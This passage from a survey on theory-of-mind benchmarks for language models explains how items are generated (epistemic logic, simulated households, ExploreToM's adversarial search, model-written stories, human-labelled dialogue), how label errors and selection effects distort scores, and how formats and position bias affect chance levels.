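*MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) generates problems from dynamic epistemic logic, a branch of logic that describes what people know and how public announcements change it. It starts from a well-known puzzle in which Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are. Both say no, and each can then work out from the other's answer that they are muddy too.

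Four situations are possible at the start: both muddy, only Alice, only Bob, or neither. The father's remark rules out the last. If only Alice were muddy, she would see Bob's clean forehead and realise that the mud must be on hers. The same goes for Bob. When both say they don't know, the only situation left is that both are muddy.

A program called a model checker does this for any number of people and announcements. It keeps the situations that are still possible, and a person knows something if it is true in every remaining situation that fits what that person can see. MindGames varies who can see what in four ways:

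- Each person may have a muddy forehead and sees everyone's but their own.
- There is also a mirror, so everyone sees every forehead.
- Each person may be thirsty and knows only about their own thirst.
- Each person draws a red or black card, and the problem specifies who sees which cards.

After a series of announcements, the solver has to judge whether a statement such as "Alice can know whether Bob is muddy" is true.

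Two language researchers answered 94% of a sample correctly, and most of their mistakes came from confusing "knowing whether" with "knowing that". In 2023, GPT-4 got 14 of 20 right. In one problem, after an announcement that not everyone's forehead was muddy, it denied that Robert could know whether everyone's was. Designers can make the problems harder by adding people, since the model checker still supplies the answers.

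Unlike the Sally-Anne stories, MindGames involves no false beliefs, because in its logic whatever a person knows is true. Its problems are hard because they require drawing conclusions from what other people do not know. Sileo and Lernould also point out that a logic solver gets every problem right, although many people would hesitate to credit it with theory of mind. The same is true of the record-keeping program in the worked example, which answers every question correctly on any benchmark it generates.

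### Simulated households

In the stories so far, the solver learns what a character saw and works out what the character believes. In household benchmarks, the solver instead sees what a character does and works out what the character wants or believes. Their designers use a simulator in which a character with a given goal and beliefs searches a home for an object. The simulator records the goal and beliefs, which serve as the correct answers.

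For *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) made 134 videos this way, with an average of 36 actions each, and asked 600 questions about them. For each question, the program picks a question type and two competing explanations that fit it. GPT-4 then uses the simulator's records to write a description of the home and the actions. A model can be given the video, the text or both.

In one example, the video shows Emily walking past a wine glass on a kitchen table without picking it up. According to the text, she opens and closes a cabinet and heads for another, and there is a cupcake in the microwave. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The cupcake is more likely, because she ignored the glass. The solver needs the video to know that she passed the glass and the text to know where the cupcake is.

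Half the questions are about goals, and the other half are about beliefs, with the goal given. For instance, if Jennifer is looking for a cupcake and is about to open a cabinet that has none, does she think there is one inside? She probably does, or she wouldn't open it. In a harder type, someone walks past a container early on and doesn't go back to it even after a long, unsuccessful search. This suggests that they don't expect to find the object there, but the solver has to remember the whole search to notice.

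These answers are probable rather than certain, so Jin and colleagues also tested whether people could answer the questions. In the belief questions, whenever someone is about to open a container, the right answer is that they expect the object to be inside, whether or not it is. A solver could learn this as a fixed rule and get 200 of the 300 belief questions right. The other 100 are the long searches, which is a reason to report them separately.

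*MuMA-ToM* (2024) puts two people in the home and adds questions about how they treat each other. In one question, John asks Mary where the beer is, and she tells him. The solver must assume that Mary is trying to hinder John and work out where she thinks the beer is, presumably not where she sent him. Other questions ask whether someone is helping or hindering, or what one person thinks the other is trying to do. In this last type, the right answer is a true belief half the time and a false one half the time, so assuming that people misunderstand each other doesn't help.

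A newer benchmark, *MindPower* (2025), also uses simulated homes, but the model has to act on what it infers. It has 390 examples in which an agent should correct someone's false belief, and 200 in which it should work out a hidden goal and complete it. For example, a knife, a cutting board and a carrot together suggest that someone wants to cut carrots.

### ExploreToM: searching for stories that a model fails

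All these generators produce stories without regard to how any model will do on them. Most random stories are poor tests. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, generated random stories using ToMi's three actions: entering, leaving and moving an object. Only 13% to 32% of the stories, depending on the number of people and moves, had a question whose answer depended on whose belief it was about. False-belief questions made up less than 9% of the total. Their method, ExploreToM, instead searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong.

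First, a language model suggests a setting: names and roles, rooms, an object, containers that could plausibly hold it, and topics of conversation. Choosing these together mostly avoids the absurd combinations that ToMi sometimes produced by picking them separately.

The program then builds the plot from a larger set of actions than earlier generators had. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object to another container or another room, change it, tell others where something is, or chat about a topic. They can talk to one person in private or to the whole room. Designers must code the effect of each action on everyone's beliefs, but many actions share the same effect. For example, peeling an apple or covering it in chocolate makes a visible change that anyone who later sees the apple will notice, while poisoning it makes an invisible change that only witnesses know about.

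Two further options drop the assumption that everyone notices who else is watching. A character may watch an event in secret, or be in the room but distracted. Suppose Sally, in the worked example, secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the milk. Sally then believes the milk is in the pantry and that Anne believes so too, but Anne still thinks Sally believes it is in the fridge. The program has to update what Sally thinks about Anne but not what Anne thinks about Sally, which the simple witness rule cannot do.

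The program generates questions about first-order and second-order beliefs, about reality, and about where things were at any earlier point. Sclar and colleagues call a question interesting if asking it about someone else would change the answer. For example, "Where will Sally look?" is interesting if Anne would look somewhere different.

The search builds stories three actions at a time. For each partial story, the program asks the chosen model the first-order belief questions and calculates a score:

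score = model's accuracy so far + 0.1 × (1 − share of continuations that meet the designer's requirements)

The requirements might be three people, four important actions and two rooms. The program estimates the second term by trying 50 random continuations of the partial story. If a model answers 40% of the questions about one partial story correctly, and 30 of the 50 continuations meet the requirements, the score is 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.44. If the model answers 50% correctly for another partial story, and all its continuations meet the requirements, the score is 0.5. The program extends the first story because a lower score is better. This procedure is a version of A* search, a standard method for finding a good route without checking every possible one.

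A language model can then rewrite the plot as prose, one action at a time and in order, and another call to a model checks that each rewritten action keeps its meaning. Sclar and colleagues found that human answers matched the program's on 99 of 100 questions about the bare plots but only 89 of 100 about the prose versions. They therefore used only the plots for the benchmark and kept the prose for training.

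### How the models scored

Sclar and colleagues ran the search separately against Llama-3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, and reported first-order results for 18 combinations of actions. The best-known figures, 0% for Llama and 9% for GPT-4o, are each model's lowest score across the 18 combinations. On stories with private chats about a topic but no secret watching or distraction, Llama scored 75% and GPT-4o scored 77%. Averaged over all 18 combinations, Llama scored about 30% and GPT-4o about 38%.

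Even the lowest reported scores are uncertain, because a second table from the same experiment implies higher ones. It splits the results by whether questions were interesting. For the stories where Llama's reported score is 0%, the second table gives 31% on interesting questions and 1% on the rest. The two groups are about equal in size, so the average is about 16%. The same calculation for GPT-4o's lowest result gives 21% instead of 9%. The two tables may count different questions, but this discrepancy is reason enough to treat the headline figures with caution.

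All three models did worse on questions where everyone would give the same answer than on "interesting" questions, where people's answers would differ. GPT-4o got 58% of the interesting questions right and 37% of the others, and the gap was about as large for Llama and Mixtral. Many failures on these stories therefore come from poor state tracking, such as losing track of where an object is after several moves, rather than from confusing one person's belief with another's.

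### What difficulty means after selection

When a designer selects stories because a model fails them, the model's score on those stories no longer estimates how often it fails in general. For example, a solver that flips a coin on every yes-or-no question has a true accuracy of 50%. If each story has four such questions, the solver gets all four wrong on an average of one story in 16. If a designer generates 50 stories and keeps only the one with the lowest score, there is a 96% chance that the solver scores 0% on it, since 1 − (15/16)^50 ≈ 0.96.

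Part of a low score after selection will come from picking stories where the model happened to make a mistake, even though models do not answer at random and may well fail the same story every time. ExploreToM allows the search to test 50 partial stories for each one it produces, which gives it many chances to pick such stories.

Sclar and colleagues tested each model on stories selected to be hard for another, which gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They used 1,000 questions from each set, including second-order questions, which the search had not used.

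| Stories selected against | Llama-3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Each model does worst on the stories selected against it. GPT-4o scores 7 points lower on its own set than on Llama's, and 13 points lower than on Mixtral's. It leads Llama by 11 points on the stories selected against Llama, but by only one point on those selected against GPT-4o. On Mixtral's set, where neither model has this disadvantage, GPT-4o leads by six points. A designer who wants to compare two models should therefore select stories against a third model, or equally against both.

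Sclar and colleagues show that the stories are also hard for other models, which is good evidence that the search doesn't only find mistakes peculiar to one model. Their result does not show how hard typical stories are, so designers should also report the model's accuracy on unselected stories with the same numbers of people, actions and rooms.

The search method makes little difference. Sclar and colleagues compared it with generating many stories and keeping the hardest, using the same number of model calls. Their search lowered Llama's accuracy by only two points more, though its stories were also 1.6 actions shorter on average.

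### Why more characters can make a test easier

Accuracy on ExploreToM's stories often stayed the same or rose when there were more characters, even though having more beliefs to track would seem to make a story harder.

The likely reason is that the number of important actions was fixed. If a story has five important actions and two people, both are probably involved in most of them. With five people, some will hardly take part, and someone who walks in at the end has seen almost nothing. The program asks about everyone, so the easy questions about these minor characters raise the average score even if the questions about the main characters are as hard as before.

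The number of characters is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A designer who wants harder questions can give the extra characters more to do, or drop questions about characters who barely appear. Sclar and colleagues chose to do neither, partly to show that models scored poorly even without these changes.

### Training on generated stories

Sclar and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 8B on 79,700 ExploreToM questions with their answers. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with more deeply nested beliefs. It improved less on BigToM, whose stories come from a language model, rising from 75% to 81%. On FANToM, which uses long conversations, its score went from 0.3% to 0.2%. Sclar and colleagues attribute this result to length, since FANToM items can exceed 1,000 tokens and their training examples had at most 300.

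The gains are larger on benchmarks that more closely resemble the training data. ExploreToM includes every action that ToMi uses, so training on it amounts to practicing more varied versions of ToMi. A model trained this way can score 95% on ToMi without having improved much at following a conversation.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that very small models can learn these stories too. On 1,066 questions from ExploreToM's published data, GPT-4o scored 67%, DeepSeek-v3 65%, and a Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters 61%. They then trained five small Qwen models on 3,200 examples, including 1,200 from ExploreToM. After training on the right answers, the models scored between 90% and 96% on the bare plots, but only 70% to 78% on prose versions of the stories.

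Lu and colleagues also trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers without prescribing how to reason. The models with up to three billion parameters began to write much shorter responses. One model's responses on Hi-ToM became 88% shorter, while its accuracy rose from 41% to 79%. The researchers conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks with rules that fit the data, without simulating anyone's mental state step by step. The short responses don't prove this, since a model can track beliefs without writing them down, but the 20-point drop on prose suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to the plots' format.

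Lu and colleagues left ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions out of the training data because the answers were so unbalanced that they kept models from learning to reason correctly. Computing every answer guarantees that the answer key follows the rules, but the designer still has to check that "yes" and "no" come up equally often.

### Replacing the search with a trained generator

Testing a model on every partial story is slow, so *OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a generator to choose the actions. It also added lies, one-way mirrors and double bluffs (where one character gets another to pass on a lie to a third), and extended belief tracking to the fourth order.

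Their main target is what they call observer-self conflict, in which a character thinks that someone else's belief differs from the character's own. The idea is less new than the name suggests, since Anne is already in this state in the worked example. After she moves the milk, she knows where it is and thinks that Sally doesn't.

The larger change is in how Srishty and colleagues measure difficulty. Six small models, trained to imitate Llama-3.3-70B's judgements of 10,000 stories, score each story for features such as false beliefs, deep nesting and deception. This takes less than 50 milliseconds per story instead of about 14 seconds. But a story now counts as hard because it has features that should make it hard, whether or not any model gets it wrong. They acknowledge that the generator could learn to produce stories that only look difficult, and they recommend more checks by people or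 models.

OSCToM reports that Llama-3.1 8B scored 76% on FANToM after training on its stories, against 0.2% for the model trained on ExploreToM. These figures are not comparable. OSCToM gives Llama-3.1 8B a FANToM score of 66% without the extra training, while Sclar and colleagues give it 0.3%, so the two teams must have scored the benchmark in very different ways. In OSCToM's own results, training raised the FANToM score by 10 points and the ToMi score by 15, but the Hi-ToM score fell from 68% to 65% despite the emphasis on nested beliefs. The other models in the comparison date from 2024 and have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how today's leading models would do on stories of this kind.

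## Writing stories and conversations with language models and people

A story-writing program can compute every answer, but its stories are short, stiff and mostly about where things are. Language models and people can write more natural ones. In FANToM, Kim and colleagues' benchmark of invented small talk, a typical excerpt has about 14 turns of 22 words each, while a ToMi story has about five sentences of four words each.

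Natural text can rely on everyday knowledge. If Amy puts a rubber duck in her backpack, her friend Sam can no longer easily get it, because people don't take things out of each other's bags. Natural text can also leave mental states implicit. When someone says "I'll go and get a coffee", a reader infers that she will miss the next part of the conversation.

The drawback is that a fixed rule can no longer determine the answers. If Sally leaves the kitchen in an ordinary story, the reader has to judge whether she could still hear the others from the hall, and two readers may judge differently. Someone has to decide which answer is right, and that decision has to be checked.

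### Deciding the answers before writing the text

One solution is to plan the characters' mental states first and then write text that fits them. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built BigToM this way in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 fill in an outline, writing one sentence for each part. Here is an invented example.

| Part of the outline | Sentence |
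|---|---|
| Context and desire | Ola is a courier who wants to deliver a parcel by noon. |
| Percept | She sees that her bicycle's tyres are firm. |
| Belief | She believes that the tyres are firm. |
| Event | A boy lets the air out of the front tyre. |
| Aware, or unaware | Ola sees him do it. / Ola does not see him do it. |
| Action | She gets out her pump. / She straps the parcel to the bicycle. |

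GPT-4 also writes the questions and two answers to each, one for an aware character and one for an unaware character. A program then assembles the items by leaving out different sentences:

- Forward belief: the story says whether Ola saw the boy, and the solver says what she believes about the tyres.
- Forward action: the story says whether she saw him, and the solver says what she will do.
- Backward belief: the story says only what she does, and the solver works out what she believes. If she gets out her pump, she presumably knows that a tyre is flat.

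The program makes 25 versions of each of 200 outlines, for a total of 5,000 items. Some versions state Ola's initial belief, and some replace the event that matters with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play.

Nobody has to judge the items one by one if every sentence does what it is meant to do, but even a small mistake can make an answer unreliable. If GPT-4 had written "She cycles off" as the unaware action, for example, Ola would feel the flat tyre at once, so "firm" would no longer be reliably correct.

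Having GPT-4 take a test it wrote is less circular than it may seem, because it has the whole outline when it writes the items and only part of it when it answers them. Gandhi and colleagues also had Claude 2 write a set of items, and GPT-4 did about as well on those as on its own.

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the DynToM benchmark from stories with five linked scenes. GPT-4-Turbo plans what the main character believes, feels, intends and does in each scene, and what causes each change, before it writes the dialogue. For instance, Ben might start out excited because he believes his sister's café will do well. Then she mentions some unpaid bills, and in the next scene he believes the café is failing and feels worried. The answers to "How does Ben feel in the second scene?" and "What changed his belief?" come from the plan. So do the wrong options,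 which are his states in other scenes or his other states in the same scene. The benchmark has 1,100 storylines with 71 questions each.

The right answer is whatever the plan contains, even if the dialogue doesn't show it clearly. In the paper's example, Angela is "concerned" about her friend Kevin in one scene and has "growing concern" in the next. The question is how her emotion changes, and one option is that it doesn't. That option is wrong according to the answer key, but a reader who sees the same worry in both scenes could reasonably choose it.

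*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from the characters' own thoughts. Two copies of Llama 3 play people with different personalities and private goals. Before each utterance, the model speaking has to complete a phrase in brackets, such as "I feel" or "I think that she feels". A program deletes this thought before passing the utterance to the other model.

Suppose Dana has broken Omar's mug. The model playing her writes the thought "I feel guilty" and then tells Omar that he looks well rested. The model playing Omar receives only the compliment and writes "I think that she feels cheerful". The right answer to "What does Omar think Dana feels?" is therefore "cheerful". Omar's belief is false, although nobody planned the misunderstanding.

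The three wrong options are thoughts that the same character had at other turns, so they sound as natural as the right answer. Wrong options that people write, by contrast, tend to be shorter than right ones. The drawback is that a wrong option can also be true if the character's mood lasts. For example, if Dana feels guilty at both her third and fifth turns, a thought from one can also be true at the other.

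### Working out the answers from what characters saw or heard

The correct answers to FANToM's questions depend on who was present for each part of a conversation. A version of GPT-3 writes the conversations, in which people leave and come back while the others keep talking. For example, Priya, Tom and Lena might be discussing holidays when Priya leaves to take a phone call. While she is away, Lena says she has booked a week in Porto. When Priya returns, Tom and Lena are talking about packing.

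The model then writes a factual question, "Where is Lena going?", and two answers. The answer based on the whole conversation is that Lena is going to Porto, and the answer based only on what Priya heard is that nobody has said. The final step turns these into a question about what Priya believes, for which the second answer is correct. Kim and colleagues built the questions in stages because models were poor at writing theory-of-mind questions directly.

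Some benchmarks use conversations because narrators tend to explain too much. If Priya is outside while the others discuss Porto, a narrator might write that she doesn't know about it, which gives the answer away. People rarely say such things in conversation. But the answer key is correct only if nobody mentions Porto after Priya returns, and a model writing natural small talk could easily include such a mention.

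Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenToM*, gave characters reasons for what they do. Their method has four steps:

1. A program gives two characters likes and dislikes, and beliefs about each other's. It makes one of them considerate, inconsiderate or spiteful.
2. GPT-3.5 suggests three ways this character might move an object, with a motive for each, and picks the one most in character.
3. The program writes a plot that states whether the other character sees the move.
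4. GPT-3.5 turns the plot into a story of about 200 words without describing how the other character feels about it.

For example, Ravi loves liquorice, but Ines thinks he hates it. She hides the jar in her desk to be considerate, and Ravi sees her do it. When asked how Ravi feels about this, a solver should answer that he dislikes it, because he doesn't know why she did it. Xu and colleagues included mistaken beliefs like hers so that kind characters would sometimes upset people. Otherwise a solver could answer from the character's personality alone.

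People label whether each character knows that the object has moved, whether the object is now easier to reach, and how the observer feels. Rules then derive some of the other answers from these labels. For example, if Ravi knows about the move, he thinks the desk is fuller than before, and otherwise he thinks it is as full as before. This saves work, but one wrong label can produce several wrong answers.

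The prose can also make unclear something that was clear in the plot. In one of the published stories, Hazel watches from an attic doorway as Mary takes some slippers to a coffee table downstairs, but it is unclear whether Hazel could see the coffee table from the attic.

### Having people label real dialogue

*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses negotiations between real people from the existing CaSiNo collection. Participants played campsite neighbours dividing up spare food, water and firewood. Annotators read each dialogue round by round and recorded each person's order of preference and what each thought the other's order was. If Jo says her children eat a lot and she has brought her own water, the annotators would put food first, firewood second and water last. They would also record that her neighbour now believes this is her order.

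The original organisers gave every participant an order of preference before the negotiation. The benchmark instead uses the order revealed in the dialogue so far, which is fairer to the solver but makes the right answer a matter of interpretation. In the paper's sample dialogue, one camper says food matters more to them than firewood, but later demands all the firewood. The answer key still ranks firewood last for this camper. That may well be right, since people bluff when they bargain, but the demand alone suggests otherwise.

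For intentions, Chan and colleagues converted CaSiNo's existing labels for negotiation tactics, which carried over at least one doubtful label. In the same dialogue, the other camper asks for all the firewood and adds, "You're close to the forest, you won't need firewood." One of the available categories is for playing down the other side's needs, but the answer key lists this utterance as having no clear intention, so a model that chose that category would lose the point.

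The more recent *ToMAS* (2026) starts from failures recorded while several language models were working together. Annotators use written criteria to decide which failures can become test items. Like the negotiations, these items come from real events, so no one has to invent a plausible misunderstanding.

### How the builders checked their items

The table shows the main checks for each benchmark. The figures for NegotiationToM and ToMAS are kappas, which measure agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

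| Benchmark | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | Two authors rated 100 outlines | 92% and 96% followed the required structure |
| DynToM | Four annotators rated characters, plans and scenes | 8%, 14.6% and 11.3% rejected |
| ToMATO | Three annotators read each conversation | 5.8% of conversations rejected |
| FANToM | Three workers read each conversation, and workers verified answers | 10 of 256 conversations revised, about 8.6% of question sets removed |
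| OpenToM | Three annotators answered 500 questions | 99% agreement on location, 87% on the observer's attitude |
| NegotiationToM | Annotators labelled preferences and beliefs | Kappa of 0.72 to 0.85 |
| ToMAS | Annotators applied the conversion criteria | Kappa of 0.92 |

These figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because a high rejection rate may mean that the drafts were poor or that the reviewers were strict. If DynToM's three rates apply one after another, only about 70% of the material survived (0.92 × 0.854 × 0.887 ≈ 0.70), but we can infer little from this about how many faults remain. Xu and colleagues also revised 17.8% of their draft stories, but mainly to remove wording that gave answers away.

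Agreement between annotators depends on what they are asked to judge. ToMAS's kappa shows that annotators apply the criteria in the same way, but this does not guarantee that each finished item has a single right answer. In NegotiationToM, agreement was lowest on the middle preference, partly because two annotators who differ only in the order of two neighbouring items always disagree about the middle one but still agree about either the first or the last.

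Testing people on the finished items is more informative. People scored 87.3% on ToMATO and 77.7% on DynToM. Faulty items probably account for some of the lost points, but people also make mistakes. On DynToM's questions about what a character did in a given scene, people scored 76.7% and GPT-4o scored 95.1%, so most of those questions were answerable. Ten students had worked through 23,430 questions, at least 2,300 each, and may have got tired.

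ToMATO's results on false beliefs about emotions are harder to interpret. People scored 71.9% and GPT-4o mini 72.0%. The model may be as good as people at these questions, or the conversations may not reveal enough for either to infer the speakers' thoughts. GPT-4o mini also helped decide which questions to keep, so its score may be slightly inflated.

### What happened when people relabelled BigToM

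BigToM best illustrates how much depends on checking the generated material. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 made common-sense errors in 1% to 3% of it. They also asked 200 people to rate sample items for clarity and coherence, and BigToM's items scored at least as well as items written by experts.

Two years later, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, had 510 people relabel 600 of the items, with about 13 judgements per item. They kept only the 249 items (42%) with more than 90% agreement. When they read the discarded items, they often found incoherent stories or debatable answer options.

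The table compares the average agreement with GPT-4's accuracy in the original study, on stories that state the character's initial belief.

| Question type | People's agreement | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward belief, unaware | 94% | 99% |
| Forward belief, aware | 78% | 91% |
| Forward action, unaware | 69% | 92% |
| Forward action, aware | 90% | 98% |
| Backward belief, unaware | 79% | 77% |
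| Backward belief, aware | 68% | 62% |

Backward-belief questions in which the character is aware of the change had both the lowest agreement and the lowest accuracy. Gandhi and colleagues had found that people got only 82% of these right, and 72% of those in which the character is unaware of it. They attributed this to uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change.

One of their published examples has a more basic problem, an ambiguous question. Azola is expecting a book. The wind blows the package off her doorstep, and a neighbour replaces it with one that contains a scarf. Azola then "retrieves the original package with the book". The question is whether she believes that "the package" contains the book or a scarf. The answer key has a scarf, presumably because she knows about the package now on her doorstep. But the last package mentioned in the story is the one with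 the book, so a solver who answers "the book" has probably understood the story.

The pattern was different for forward-action questions with an unaware character, where GPT-4 did well and people disagreed. In one of these stories, dense fog reduces visibility on the trail Rashid is climbing, but he doesn't notice it. According to the key, he will hike on confidently. People may find it hard to accept that a hiker could miss fog all around him. GPT-4 wrote the story and may be more likely to answer according to its premise.

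The discarded 58% probably includes many items with correct labels, because two dissenters among 13 judgements are enough to remove an item. If each person has a 10% chance of slipping up on a good item, about 38% of good items will fail the test. Slips were likely, since the participants had no tutorial. The share of faulty items is probably well below 58%, but a figure as low as 3% is hard to believe.

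On the 249 remaining items, GPT-4o scored 98.0%, Llama 3.3 70B 96.4% and Qwen 2.5 72B 94.0%, so BigToM is close to saturation without the disputed items. Those items must have accounted for some of its earlier difficulty, but not necessarily because they were faulty, since the filter also removes sound questions that people find hard. Testing the same models separately on the faulty and the merely difficult discarded items would show how much each kind contributed.

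Kim and colleagues also found problems in MMToM-QA, the benchmark of simulated households. Some objects were in implausible places, such as a remote control in a fridge. A solver could therefore answer wrongly by making the reasonable assumption that the remote was in the living room. The team replaced the names of rooms and objects with lettered labels, such as Room C and Object E.

Renaming removes useful expectations along with misleading ones. Nobody can guess that Object E is probably in Room C the way they could guess that milk is in the kitchen. GPT-4o still answered only 56.5% of the 200 renamed two-option questions correctly, so odd placements cannot be the only reason the benchmark is hard. The team did not report scores with the original names, which would have shown how much the odd placements mattered.

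### How wrong labels limit a score

If 8% of the labels on a benchmark are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 92%, because it loses a point every time it correctly disagrees with the key. For an imperfect solver on a test with two options, the expected score is:

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Here a is the solver's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. The last term is included because a wrong answer to a mislabelled question earns a point. A solver with a true accuracy of 90% would score 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 83.6%. The true 10-point gap between this solver and a perfect one therefore appears as 8.4 points.

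Ambiguous items lower scores less. If 8% of items have two equally good answers and the key lists one of them at random, a perfect solver gets half of those right and scores 96%.

Wrong labels lower scores much more when a benchmark gives credit for a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly. With six questions per story and an independent 8% chance that each label is wrong, a model that makes no mistakes gets full marks on only 0.92^6, or 61%, of the stories. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model has serious trouble with theory of mind.

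Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose a benchmark has six question types of equal size, and 30% of the labels are wrong in one type and none in the others. A perfect solver would score 95% overall but only 70% on the faulty type, and the designer may report that this type of reasoning is especially difficult.

A score above the limit is a warning too. To score 97% when 8% of the labels are wrong, a model has to match the answer key on at least five-eighths of the mislabelled items. It may have memorised the answers, or it may make the same mistakes as whoever labelled the items.

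### Finding faulty items before release

BigToM's history suggests that designers should have people answer the questions, as CogToM's reviewers did, and without seeing the answer key. People tend to be lenient when asked whether an item makes sense, and they may accept the official answer without considering the alternatives if they are shown it.

Designers also need to estimate how many faults remain. They can have careful readers work out the correct answer for each item in a random sample of the finished set. If 8 labels out of 100 are wrong, the true share is probably between about 4% and 15%, so a perfect solver would score between 85% and 96%. A larger sample narrows the range. Checking each question type separately shows whether the errors are concentrated in certain types.

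Models can help find the items most worth rereading. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the key. They had 114 models answer about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and fitted a curve to each question:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance that a model's answer matches the key, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. P approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones.

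For a sound question, even a hard one, d should be close to 1 because a strong enough model will find the right answer. If a question is mislabelled, stronger models more often choose the answer that the key counts as wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted a curve to each question twice, first with d set to 1 and then with d set to 0, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

This method flagged 874 questions, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the other questions. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no clear answer, 95% were mislabelled. A simpler method, which a small team could carry out in an afternoon, ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key and reached 91.5%. However, GPT-5.4 decided which labels counted as wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong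 models, so the method and the standard for judging it are not fully independent.

None of the seven benchmarks tests theory of mind, where strong models might share a real weakness. Kim and colleagues' results on ParaphrasedToMi, the reworded version of ToMi, show how hard it can be to tell such a weakness from a bad label. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high, its score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief questions, so the average stayed at 64%.

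If stronger models generally behaved like this, Land and Bikel's method would flag many of the true-belief questions as mislabelled. Some may be mislabelled, because they use loose paraphrases such as "approached" for "entered". But o3-mini may also give the false-belief answer to any story of this kind, in which case the labels are right. To find out, a designer would have to read the flagged stories and check whether the text makes clear that the character saw the move.

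## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

Once the stories are sound, a designer has to decide what to ask about them and what counts as a right answer. Reported scores on FANToM, a benchmark whose characters leave a conversation and miss part of it, show how much these choices matter. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports up to 97.5%, counting only 324 questions about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports an average of 80.0% on questions about who knows a given fact. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports 37.9% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 when every answer in a set has to be right.

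The three figures belong to different systems, so scoring doesn't explain the whole spread, but nobody could compare them from the benchmark's name alone.

### Answer formats and chance levels

In the earlier example, Priya is out of the room when Lena mentions her trip to Porto. A designer can use several question formats to ask what Priya missed.

| Format | Example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
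| Yes/no | Does Priya know where Lena is going? | 50% |
| Multiple choice | Where does Priya think Lena is going? (four options) | 25% |
| List | Which of Priya, Tom and Lena know where Lena is going? | 14% |
| Free text | Where does Priya think Lena is going? | Depends on the marking |

The figure for lists assumes that the guesser names at least one person and picks each of the seven possible groups equally often. With five people there are 31 possible groups, and a random guess is right about 3% of the time. The figure for yes/no questions assumes that the guesser picks "yes" and "no" equally often. But if 80% of the right answers are "no", always answering "no" scores 80%.

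Automatic marking can make even free-text questions easy to get right by guessing. Kim and colleagues used a program that turns sentences into vectors, and counted an answer as correct if it was closer to "Priya does not know" than to "Priya believes Lena is going to Porto". This reduces the question to a choice between two options, so nonsense can be marked correct. Falcon Instruct 40B, prompted to think step by step, scored 72.1% this way, while GPT-4 scored 65.3% without such a prompt. But Falcon's answers shared few words with the reference answers, with an overlap score of 18 against GPT-4's 48. Kim and colleagues therefore require a model to do well on both measures.

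### Position bias

A model answering multiple-choice questions may be biased toward a certain letter or position, whatever the option says. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 84% of 50 questions correctly, which looked unremarkable. But it had chosen D, the last option, 22 times, about twice as often as expected. When the researchers also showed it the options in other orders and used the majority answer, four answers changed and accuracy rose to 92%.

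If D is always the last option, we can't tell whether a model that picks it too often is biased toward the letter or the position. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) tried to separate the two by shuffling the symbols and the option texts independently, but the bias changed unpredictably. CogToM avoids the problem by rotating the right answer through all four letters, which works for either kind of bias.

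There are two ways to score the results. Take a solver that knows the answer to 60% of the questions and picks A for the rest:

- Averaging over the rotations gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) also averages over the four positions, and found that some models avoided D.
- Giving credit only if all four answers are right, as *CMMU* (2024) does, yields 60%. A random guesser would pass a question once in 256 tries. However, a solver that knows the answer and slips once also gets nothing.

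Designers who use a model to write the questions have another reason to shuffle the answer options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models rarely put the right answer under D. If the options were left unshuffled, a model that avoids D when answering would score higher because of that bias.

### What FANToM asks

For each fact that a character missed, FANToM has six types of question, all of which depend on who knows the fact. The table shows them for the Porto example, with the original results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on short excerpts. The yes/no figures are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

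| Question | Format | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Priya think Lena is going? | Two options | 73.3 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| The same | Free text | 65.3 | 66.7 | – |
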